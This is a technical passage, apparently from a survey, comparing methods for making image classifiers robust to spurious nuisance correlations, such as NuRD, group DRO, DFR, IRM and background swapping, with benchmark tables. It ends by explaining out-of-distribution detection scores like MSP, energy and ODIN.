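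Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used a probe and three versions of each test set: the original, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images show pairings that were rare in training. In their chest X-ray task, the label is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the nuisance is the patient's sex. In their retinal scan task, the label is drusen (deposits under the retina) and the nuisance is an artificial filter that removes some image detail.

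Their network splits its representation into one part for the label and another for the nuisance. The probe uses the label's part to find the 30 most similar images, then predicts the nuisance value that most of them have.

The table shows five of the ten methods they compared. Rebalancing repeats images from the rare groups until the correlation weakens. The distance correlation and mutual information methods penalise dependence between the two parts of the representation. The adversarial method uses a single representation and trains it to make the nuisance hard to predict. Test scores are AUROC, the measure Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia, and probe scores are accuracy. Both are in per cent, with chance at 50.

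| Method | X-rays, original | X-rays, inverted | X-rays, probe | Retina, original | Retina, inverted | Retina, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79 | 46 | 85 | 99 | 74 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67 | 99 | 90 | 80 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54 | 99 | 98 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52 | 98 | 97 | 53 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 61 | 99 | 92 | 65 |

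The original retinal test set contains no filtered images, and every method scored 98 or 99 on it. Nobody could have predicted from those scores that ERM would drop to 74 on the inverted set.

Predictions can be independent of the nuisance even when the probe score is high, because the final layer doesn't have to use all the information in the representation. In a third task, with handwritten digits, rebalancing raised the inverted score from 88 to 97, although the probe still predicted stroke thickness correctly 84% of the time, slightly more than with ERM. This fits the theory, in which a representation can contain the nuisance and still be uncorrelating.

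Scores also vary between training runs, so a comparison based on one run of each method could easily mislead. ERM's inverted score on the retinal scans had a standard deviation of 15 points across five runs. On Waterbirds, ERM's average score over ten runs in *Nuisances via Negativa* had a standard error of 1.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs.

### NuRD's four experiments

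Puli and colleagues compared NuRD with ERM on four two-class tasks in which the relation between nuisance and label reverses at test time. They ran each method with ten random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on the reversed test data, in per cent, where chance is 50%. The NuRD results are for the version that uses weights, with λ = 1.

| Task | Nuisance given to NuRD | ERM | NuRD | Point of reference |
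|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Gaussian | z itself | 39 | 58 | 62, the best linear uncorrelating representation |
| Coloured-MNIST | Most intense pixel | 10 | 75 | 75, the highest possible without using colour |
| Waterbirds | 14-pixel border | 66 | 83 | 90, a model trained on balanced data |
| Pneumonia | 4-pixel border | 37 | 61 | – |

The Gaussian task is the best test of the independence penalty, because it is the only one in which the nuisance cannot be computed from the input. The label y is 0 or 1, and

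z ~ N(a(2y − 1), 1), x₁ ~ N(y − z, 9), x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.01)

with a = 0.5 in training and a = −0.9 in testing. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the second input is the less noisy one. The best predictor for the training data scores 39% on the test data, the same as the ERM network. With perfect weights and unlimited data but no penalty, the score would be about 47%, still below chance. The penalty therefore probably accounts for much of NuRD's 58%.

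On Coloured-MNIST, weighting alone should be enough, because it leaves the digit as the only useful clue. NuRD reached the highest accuracy possible given the random label noise.

The Waterbirds networks trained on 3,020 images. NuRD closed 17 points of the 24-point gap between ERM and the model trained on balanced data. The remaining 7 points could be due to the small number of exceptions, about 300 images, or to background information that the border misses.

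The pneumonia result is the weakest. NuRD scored 61%, which is 24 points better than ERM but only 11 points better than guessing, and Puli and colleagues say this is too low for clinical use. The low resolution of the images may partly explain the low accuracy. With 400 test images, the score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and running more seeds on the same images does not reduce it.

The generative version of NuRD did worse. It scored 41% on pneumonia, only 4 points above ERM, and did no better than chance on Waterbirds.

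The experiments compared NuRD only with ERM, so they show that NuRD improves on ordinary training, but not that it is the best way to use a recorded nuisance. Many alternatives need training data from several environments, which these tasks do not provide. Puli and colleagues also created the 90% correlations by selecting or altering examples, and real correlations are often weaker.

### Reruns and later tests

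*Nuisances via Negativa* ran NuRD with weights but no penalty. One run on Waterbirds masked a central square 196 pixels wide, leaving the same 14-pixel border as the original experiment. Puli and colleagues got 86.9% with it, compared with 83% for the original method with the penalty. The new classifiers also trained for 20 epochs instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Still, these results don't suggest that the penalty is needed on Waterbirds, which agrees with the theory for a nuisance that can be fully determined from the image.

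The cardiomegaly runs in the same paper used 18,000 training images of 224×224 pixels and 1,000 test images. Their better scores show that the method can work on larger X-rays, at least for a condition that changes the heart's visible outline. Since NuRD did poorly on pneumonia even when given the hospital, an imperfect border cannot fully explain the original weak result.

McConnell (2025), an independent researcher, reimplemented both steps in *Meta Learning not to Learn*. He used a version of the two-class Gaussian task in which the label has three times as much influence on the inputs. He compared an ordinary model, one given the ideal representation x₁ + x₂, and one that learned its representation with weights and a critic. On shifted data, the learned representation did as well as the ideal one, and both did far better than the ordinary model.

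The learned representation did slightly better than the ideal one on data like the training set, which suggests that it had kept some of the nuisance. A second experiment supports this. McConnell added a random offset, different for each task, to both inputs and gave the model its value. When the critic did not receive the offset, giving it to the model improved predictions on familiar data but made them worse on shifted data. The problem disappeared when he used the ideal representation or gave the critic the offset too.

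McConnell's tests use only simulated numbers, so independent support for NuRD on images is indirect. Müller and Berens did not test NuRD, but they tested similar components. Adding a distance-correlation penalty to rebalancing raised the inverted score from 90 to 98 on the retinal scans. On the chest X-rays, the same penalty raised the score only from 84 to 85, well within the variation between runs, and the adversarial method lowered it to 72. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the task and the type of penalty.

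The mutual-information penalty, whose estimator resembles NuRD's critic, did well even without rebalancing. This is surprising, because if two parts of a representation accurately predict correlated labels, they cannot be independent. NuRD avoids this conflict by weighting the data first.

Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation. On the digits, no method improved much on ERM when the correlation was 85% or weaker. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points on the inverted test set, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30 points. The pattern on the chest X-rays was less regular. Results at 90% or 95% may overstate how much these methods would help a developer whose data contain a weaker correlation.

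*Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (2024) adapts NuRD to jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The nuisance is the jet's mass, which is a continuous quantity. The researchers divide the masses into bins and weight each jet by N/nᵢ, where N is the number of jets in its class and nᵢ is the number of those in its bin. NuRD's usual weight can be written as

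p(y)/p(y | z) = p(z)/p(z | y)

The new weight leaves out the factor p(z), so every mass bin counts equally, including bins with few jets. Mass and class still become independent. The critic receives the class, the mass and a representation of 20 numbers.

### When class frequencies also change

NuRD's four experiments keep the two classes equally common, or nearly so, in training and testing. In practice, the frequency of a disease can change along with the scanner. Developers who know the new frequencies before training can include them in the weights, as described earlier. They can also correct the probabilities of a finished classifier:

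p_new(y | r) ∝ p⊥(y | r) × p_new(y)/p_old(y)

They then divide the results by their sum so that the total is 1. This is Bayes' rule with a new prior probability for each class.

For example, pneumonia made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images that Zech and colleagues collected, but 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose a classifier trained at the first rate gives an image a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The correction multiplies the odds by

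(0.012/0.988) / (0.342/0.658) ≈ 0.023

so the new odds are about 0.09 to 1 and the probability is about 9%. The correction never changes which of two images ranks higher, so it leaves the AUROC as it was.

The formula assumes that the representation has the same distribution within each class before and after the change. Joint independence guarantees this when only the class frequencies and the nuisance's relation to the label change. A classifier that still uses the scanner as a clue will give wrong probabilities even after the correction. The formula also assumes that the label keeps the same meaning. Looser labelling at Mount Sinai accounts for part of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2%, so the 9% in the example would be unreliable.

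If the new frequency π is unknown, developers can estimate it from the share f of new images that the classifier flags as diseased. Let s be the share of diseased images that it flags and u the share of healthy images that it flags, both measured on weighted held-out data. Then

f = sπ + u(1 − π), so π = (f − u)/(s − u)

With s = 0.8, u = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the estimate is 14%. This again assumes that s and u stay the same when the classifier is in use. If the classifier relies on the nuisance, both change when the correlation between the nuisance and the label changes.

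## Choosing another method when less, or more, is known

NuRD suits developers who have one dataset and something that stands in for the nuisance, such as the border of each image. Some projects have more information, such as a record of every background, while others have only images and labels. Group labels record each image's combination of label and nuisance. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all.

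### Group labels for the training data

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). ERM minimises the average loss over all images, while group DRO minimises the average loss of the group where it is highest:

θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. These weights therefore depend on how hard each combination is to classify as well as how common it is, while NuRD's depend only on how common it is.

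The method fails when a network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

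The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual setting for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. With a penalty this strong, no network can fit every training image. ERM then makes its errors mostly in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Models still generalise worse on small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is tuned, to give small groups more weight in training.

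Group DRO needs a few groups with many images in each. If the nuisance is an image border, every picture forms its own group, and Puli and colleagues point out that minimising the worst loss then encourages memorisation. Groups can also be too broad. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a rare group of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods.

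Balanced subsampling, the undersampling described earlier, is a simple alternative. On Waterbirds it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each group. In the results collected in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), its worst-group accuracy is still 89.1%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. The gap is larger on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where balanced subsampling scores 68.9% and group DRO 77.7%.

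### Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary networks often learn the right features but weight them badly. They trained ERM networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on the usual scenes and on birds on a plain grey background. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Correlation in training | Usual scenes | Plain grey |
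|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network that had never seen an exception could recognise the birds once the background was gone. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore keeps the network and replaces only its last layer:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Take a separate set of images with recorded groups, and discard images until all groups are the same size.
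3. Compute the network's penultimate representation for these images.
4. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random balanced subsets, and average the weights.

Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning, and retraining takes minutes even on ImageNet-sized data. DFR scored 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the validation images. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports further gains on Waterbirds from whitening, which transforms the features so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

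DFR depends on the first network having learned the object's features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that stack a nuisance handwritten digit above a harder picture that determines the label. When the digit always agreed with the label and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck, the new last layer could not recover the label well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested DFR on medical data (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

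DFR is also limited when features mix information about the label with the nuisance. In the Gaussian example, refitting on balanced data gives 3x₁ + 5x₂, which still contains the nuisance, rather than the safe sum x₁ + x₂. DFR corresponds to applying NuRD's weighting step to the last layer, without the independence penalty.

### Data from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in the paper on cows and camels, does not need a record of the nuisance. It needs at least two environments, and looks for a representation on which one final classifier is the best possible in all of them. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

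minimise over f: Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e. The number w scales the classifier's output and so makes its answers more or less confident. The penalty is zero when no environment would benefit from a small change in confidence. Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead penalises differences between the losses:

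minimise over f: Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R_1, …, R_m)

The original Coloured-MNIST shows how IRM and REx work. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the digit matches the label 75% of the time in both. A classifier that always gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 85% is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so IRM penalises it. REx also penalises it, because its log losses differ between the environments, at 0.51 and 0.34 nats. A classifier that uses the digit has a loss of 0.56 nats in each environment and no penalty under either method. However, the digit classifier's total loss is higher, at 1.12 nats against 0.85, so it has the lower REx objective only when the penalty weight β is above about 37.

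If colour had matched the label equally often in both environments, neither penalty would have detected it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the same point about IRM, which doesn't need the nuisance to be recorded or easy to learn, but does need its relation to the label to vary between environments. REx has a further weakness, which is that if one environment contains blurrier pictures, it penalises even a classifier that ignores the nuisance, because the classifier's losses are unequal.

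Splitting a single dataset into environments by nuisance value, with red digits in one and green digits in the other, does not work, as Puli and colleagues explain. No picture could belong to both environments, so a network can identify the environment from the picture and learn a separate rule for each. The ordinary predictor, which follows colour, is already the best possible among the red digits and among the green ones, so IRM's penalty is zero. In their version of the task, its losses in the two environments are also equal by symmetry, so REx's penalty is zero too.

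A better way to get two environments from one dataset would be to weight the data differently for each. If the background is recorded, the original data could serve as an environment with ρ = 0.9 and the nuisance-randomised data as one with ρ = 0.5. Puli and colleagues suggest this but don't test it.

### Matching representations across nuisance values

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) try to remove the nuisance from the representation. Ganin and colleagues designed them in 2016 for moving a classifier between sources of data, but the nuisance can take the place of the source. An auxiliary model d tries to predict z from the representation, while the main network tries to predict the label and make d fail:

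minimise over r and f: L_label(f(r(x)), y) − λ L_nuisance(d(r(x)), z)

Meanwhile, d minimises L_nuisance. If the main network succeeds completely, r is independent of z.

When label and nuisance are correlated in the training data, this independence removes most of the information about the label. Suppose ρ = 0.95, the two kinds of bird are equally common, and so are the two backgrounds. Waterbirds then make up 95% of the pictures on water and 5% of those on land, but a classifier whose answers are independent of the background must label the same share q of each as waterbirds. It is therefore wrong on at least |0.95 − q| of the pictures on water and at least |q − 0.05| of those on land. These two shares average at least 0.45, so its accuracy on such data cannot exceed 55%.

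For other correlations above 0.5, the limit is 1.5 − ρ. A representation r that is independent of the background z satisfies I(r; y) ≤ H(y | z), the uncertainty about the label y that remains once the background is known. At ρ = 0.95, this is 0.29 bits of the one bit needed to identify the bird. Even a perfect bird recogniser is not independent of the background, because its answers are correlated with the background whenever the birds are.

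Weighting the data beforehand removes the conflict. The class-conditional form, CDANN, avoids it without weights by also giving d the label. The representation then has to match across backgrounds only within each kind of bird, a requirement that a perfect bird recogniser meets at any ρ.

Both forms need enough pictures for each nuisance value. When the nuisance is an image border, many values appear in only one picture, and therefore with only one label, so there is nothing to match. CORAL, a simpler related method, aligns only the covariances of the features. It doesn't require training an adversary, but it can miss other kinds of dependence.

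### A causal account of the nuisance

Veitch and colleagues proposed counterfactual invariance in 2021. A representation is counterfactually invariant if, for each picture, changing only the background behind the bird would leave the representation the same. Nobody can observe both versions of a real photograph, so the method uses a condition that ordinary data can test. When label and nuisance together produce the picture, as in a nuisance-varying family, counterfactual invariance implies that r is independent of z given y, which is CDANN's condition.

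A feature can be statistically independent of the background and still change when the background changes. For example, suppose half of all pictures contain a speck of dust, whatever the bird or background. A feature that is 1 when a picture has either dust or water, but not both, and 0 otherwise is independent of the background, but replacing the water with land would change its value.

Makar and colleagues (2022) weight the data as NuRD does, but penalise only the dependence between r and z. They also assume that the picture contains features of the object that the nuisance does not affect, and that these features and the nuisance together contain all the information in the picture about the label.

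| Method | Data | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | Training data | r ⊥ z |
| CDANN, counterfactual invariance | Training data | r ⊥ z given y |
| Makar and colleagues | Weighted data | r ⊥ z |
| Uncorrelating representation | Weighted data | y ⊥ z given r |
| NuRD's penalty | Weighted data | (y, r) ⊥ z |

CDANN's condition and NuRD's penalty allow the same representations. NuRD's penalty is zero exactly when r is independent of z given y, which is CDANN's condition, and weighting does not change p(r | y, z). Both can therefore lose useful information, as Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues shows.

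The methods differ in practice because no penalty works perfectly. Without weights, a network can still lower its ordinary loss by using the background, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. Puli and colleagues also note that the theory of Veitch and of Makar requires a discrete nuisance, and that the algorithms of both can handle only a nuisance with a few values.

Makar's penalty is weaker than NuRD's. Suppose a clue to the bird is right 90% of the time over water and 60% over land, and takes each of its two values equally often over both. The clue is independent of the background, so Makar's method doesn't penalize it. On weighted data with equal amounts of water and land, the clue is right 75% of the time, and the classifier learns that probability. If nearly all new pictures are taken over land, the average log loss is 0.73 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 from ignoring the picture.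 NuRD would penalize the clue because its reliability depends on the background. Makar's assumption about unaffected features excludes this case, so developers need to check it before relying on the weaker penalty.

Sometimes the nuisance is also known when the classifier is in use. For instance, a hospital knows which scanner took each X-ray. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2019) give the nuisance to the classifier as an extra input and learn p⊥(y | x, z). By Theorem 1, this is the best choice on every member of the family, and it needs no independence penalty.

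### Learning from the mistakes of a first network

Just Train Twice does not require the nuisance to be known during training. It trains a first network for a limited time, treats the images that network gets wrong as the exceptions, and trains a second network with a higher weight on those images. Puli and colleagues note that this assumes the first network's mistakes come from its reliance on the nuisance.

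In a set of 1,000 coloured digits, 900 might have the colour that usually goes with their label. A first network that follows colour misclassifies the other 100. If each of those 100 gets a weight of 9, colour no longer predicts the label, as after NuRD's weighting. With a much higher weight, the second network would learn the reverse of the colour rule, which can also happen in NuRD when the weight model is overconfident. The first network's training also has to stop before it memorises every image, because it would then have no mistakes to upweight. Developers therefore have to tune both the weight and the training time, and the original method does this with group labels.

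Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) combines this idea with DFR. It retrains only the last layer and gives more weight to images that the first network classified poorly.

The objection behind the earlier proof with two signs applies to these methods, because nothing in a single dataset shows which feature is the nuisance. Just Train Twice avoids it only by assuming that the feature an ordinary network relies on is the nuisance. Suppose the coloured shapes were fruit, with colour as a stable sign of ripeness and shape as the nuisance. The training data would be identical, so the method would still produce a classifier that follows shape. If the relation between shape and ripeness then reversed, this classifier's accuracy would be 25%, while the ordinary network's would still be 90%.

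Tuning with group labels also supplies some of the information that is missing during training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method it compares uses group information to select the final model, including those designed to train without it. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have group labels should use them to improve the model, not just to choose its settings.

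### Editing the pictures

Another way to specify the nuisance feature is to change it while keeping the label. Unlike weighting, this can supply combinations that the training data lack. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes training a small network to separate birds from backgrounds, filling the holes left by the birds with an image generator, and pasting each bird onto random backgrounds. For Waterbirds, one person marked the bird in 287 images on a 16×16 grid, which took just over four hours. Marking too little of the image as bird greatly reduced accuracy, but marking too much did little harm. The method cannot remove a nuisance that affects the object itself, such as a scanner's effect on how the lungs look.

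Editing one nuisance can increase the harm from another. Alavi (2026) analyses this in *Peel, Don't Whack*, using a simple model where each feature contributes independent odds for a label. Suppose the object gives odds of 4 to 1 for the true label, the background gives 9 to 1 for its usual label, and a second object that often appears in the scene gives about 5.7 to 1. When only the background is misleading, the odds for the true label are 4 × 5.7/9, or about 2.5 to 1, so the classifier is right. If developers randomise the second object but not the background, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the classifier is wrong. Alavi proves that, in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as edits cover more nuisances, although accuracy on individual groups can.

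Automatic edits can also change the object by mistake. In the same model, if the object's features match the label 95% of the time and one unedited nuisance matches it 90% of the time, Alavi's formula allows such mistakes in at most 5.6% of the accepted edits. If the training data contain no noise and the network fits them perfectly, a single bad edit can reduce worst-group accuracy to zero, as it did in one simulation with 1,000 examples. Alavi recommends checking a sample of edits by hand and using weight decay.

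Alavi's method proposes edits based on the classifier's mistakes. With a library of exact edits made for each benchmark, it did better on Waterbirds and a set of car pictures than methods that use group labels. With automatically generated edits, it beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

### How the methods compare

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of scores come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the other three from Roder and Schweighofer. "No exceptions" means the training images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, and its column gives scores on its hardest test with swapped pairs of backgrounds.

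| Method | Waterbirds, 2022 | CelebA, 2022 | Waterbirds, 2026 | Waterbirds, no exceptions | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 74.9 | 33.4 | 51.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | – | – | – |
| Balanced subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | – | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 82.2 | 27.6 | 47.1 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 15.1 | 39.1 |
| AFR | – | – | 78.6 | 22.2 | 41.3 |
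| CORAL | – | – | 78.4 | 22.0 | 49.8 |
| Background swapping | – | – | about 93 | 92.2 | 64.3 |

When the training data contain exceptions to the correlation, group labels help a lot. Without exceptions, group DRO, DFR, AFR and CORAL all do worse than ERM, and only methods that separate the object from the background do well. Background swapping is Roder and Schweighofer's own method, and they chose tests that suit it, but the gap is large enough to make the ranking without exceptions believable.

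Group DRO scores 9 points lower on Waterbirds in the 2026 comparison than in earlier results. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by average validation accuracy, whereas the earlier results used validation data with group labels for tuning. DFR scores only about 2 points lower. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), DFR also had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds and two other datasets, by 0.7 to 11.2 points.

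IRM has a weaker record. In *$A^2$* (2026), it scored 74.9% on one of the hard Spawrious tests and 60.9% on the other, compared with 71.3% and 58.7% for ERM. Group DRO scored 77.0% and 60.9%, and CORAL scored 79.7% and 68.0%.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO, DFR and several methods based on explanations of a network's decisions. It used small datasets with very strong correlations, which were also present in the validation data. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the network's answer. Because the validation data contained so few exceptions to the correlation, choosing settings was unreliable for all methods, and small differences between them are hard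 to interpret.

Neither Kirichenko and colleagues nor Roder and Schweighofer tested NuRD, and its own Waterbirds score is not comparable with those in the table.

### Whether larger pretrained models change the ranking

Better pretraining raises scores, sometimes by more than the choice of method. On Waterbirds, AFR reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy with a CLIP model in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), but 78.6% with the ResNet-50 that Roder and Schweighofer used. The CLIP result is close to DFR's 90.7% on the ResNet-50, although the two papers' set-ups differ. On MultiNLI, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* found much higher worst-group accuracy with DeBERTa-v3 than with the older BERT. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that pretraining and even the choice of optimiser can change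 results for subgroups, so a fair comparison needs a well-tuned ERM baseline.

Model size alone is less reliable. In *$A^2$*, DFR's scores on the two hard Spawrious tests rose from 86.1% and 73.4% to 90.1% and 84.9% when a vision transformer with 86 million parameters replaced one with 21 million. But among classifiers that used only the centre of each picture, a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 61.4%, while the one with 21 million scored 80.2% and 68.4%.

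Models used without task-specific training can outperform trained methods on one dataset but do worse on another. A large CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 79.9% on the Spawrious test in the table, higher than any trained method, but only 31.5% on Waterbirds, far below ERM. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that it did well on Spawrious because its training data contained many dogs, without strong links between breeds and these backgrounds. Qwen3-VL, a chat model that accepts images, scored 70.6% on Waterbirds when prompted to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction.

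Each of these tests changes the model for only a few methods, so they don't establish a new ranking of methods for large models. But they suggest trying a strong pretrained model with a retrained last layer before a more complicated method.

### From available information to a method

| What developers have | Method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Groups recorded for all training images, with many images in each | Group DRO with strong regularisation, or balanced subsampling | Memorising the rare groups |
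| Groups recorded for a small set that includes every combination | DFR | The network never learned the object's features, or they are mixed with the nuisance |
| One dataset and a complex nuisance, such as an image border | NuRD | A poor proxy, or too few exceptions |
| A recorded nuisance with few values | CDANN or a counterfactual-invariance penalty; Makar's method if its assumption holds | Losing information that only some nuisance values allow |
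| The nuisance, both in training and in use | A classifier that receives it as an input, trained on weighted data | The nuisance may be missing or wrong in use |
| Several environments with different correlations and overlapping inputs | IRM or REx | The environments differ too little |
| No exceptions, but a way to separate object from background | Background swapping | Faulty edits, or a nuisance that also affects the object |
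| No recorded nuisance, but evidence that ordinary networks rely on it | Just Train Twice or AFR | The first network's mistakes have another cause |
| Certainty that the object alone determines the label | Margin control | The picture does not fully show the label |
| Only images and labels | Collect more information first | Any method may suppress the wrong feature |

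## Why detectors miss unfamiliar objects in familiar settings

A bird classifier will sooner or later receive a picture with no bird in it. If the background is a familiar one, as with a boat on a lake, the picture is a shared-nuisance OOD input. With Y_tr for the set of labels that occur in training and Z_tr for the set of nuisance values, Zhang and Ranganath write the two conditions as

y ∉ Y_tr and z ∈ Z_tr

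The second condition requires only that the background occurred in training, no matter how often or with which bird. The boat therefore counts even when ρ = 0.5.

Such inputs are common because most systems, like the factory's, get all their images from one place. The same hospital scanner, for instance, produces images of both rare and common diseases.

### Five ways to score a picture

A detector gives each picture a score and flags it as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold. AUROC here measures how reliably the scores rank unfamiliar pictures as more unusual than familiar ones. FPR95, another common measure, is the share of unfamiliar pictures the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a lower FPR95 is better.

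The obvious score is the probability density of the picture under a generative model of the training data. Zhang and Ranganath note that this has done worse than chance on several image tasks, so many detectors reuse a trained classifier instead. For each class k, a classifier computes a number f_k(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

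Output-based detection uses the logits or these probabilities. The oldest of the scores below is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016):

MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x)

Using maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect unfamiliar pictures assumes that a classifier tends to be less confident about them. With two classes, MSP depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 9 and 6 give the same MSP as logits of 3 and 0, which is 0.95.

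The max logit score, max_k f_k(x), keeps the overall level of the logits. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with many similar classes, where a picture of a familiar dog can have a low MSP just because several breeds share the probability. Max logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% with a classifier for 365 kinds of place, but by only 0.14 points with ten classes of small photographs.

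The energy score combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Familiar pictures should have low energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a familiar photograph with an unfamiliar picture of a house number. Their maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy. An unfamiliar picture has a lower largest logit and a higher energy, so much of the difference cancels in the sum.

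ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and it first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log max_k p_k(x; T))

ODIN divides the network's outputs by a temperature T and shifts each pixel by a small amount ε. The shift tends to raise the score of familiar pictures more than that of unfamiliar ones. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures a detector accepts as familiar when it correctly accepts 95% of familiar ones. In one test, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, although Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 pictures from the same unfamiliar dataset.

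Feature-based detection uses the classifier's internal representation r(x). The Mahalanobis score, introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to the representations of each class. Each class has its own mean μ_k, and all share one covariance matrix Σ. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

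M(x) = min_k (r(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(x) − μ_k)

Σ⁻¹ makes the distance relative to the usual spread in each direction, so a small deviation counts for a lot where familiar pictures hardly vary. The original version also adjusts the pixel values, as ODIN does, and combines scores from several layers.

### An empty lake with a waterbird's confidence

A classifier trained at ρ = 0.9 that uses only the background gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for any picture with water, which corresponds to logits of 1.1 and −1.1. A duck on a lake therefore has an MSP of 0.9, a max logit of 1.1 and an energy of −1.2. An empty lake and a boat on a lake have the same scores. ODIN doesn't separate them either, because its changes to the pixels affect the output only through the background. If an indoor background gives no evidence for either class, a cat indoors has logits of 0 and 0, an MSP of 0.5 and an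 energy of −0.7, so the detector can flag it.

Real classifiers usually also use some of the bird's features. Suppose the bird gives odds of 9 to 1 for its own class, the background gives odds of ρ to 1 − ρ, and the classifier multiplies them. For an image of an empty lake, the classifier has only the background's odds. The table shows the resulting MSP.

| ρ in training | Bird on its usual background | Bird on the other background | Empty lake |
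|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

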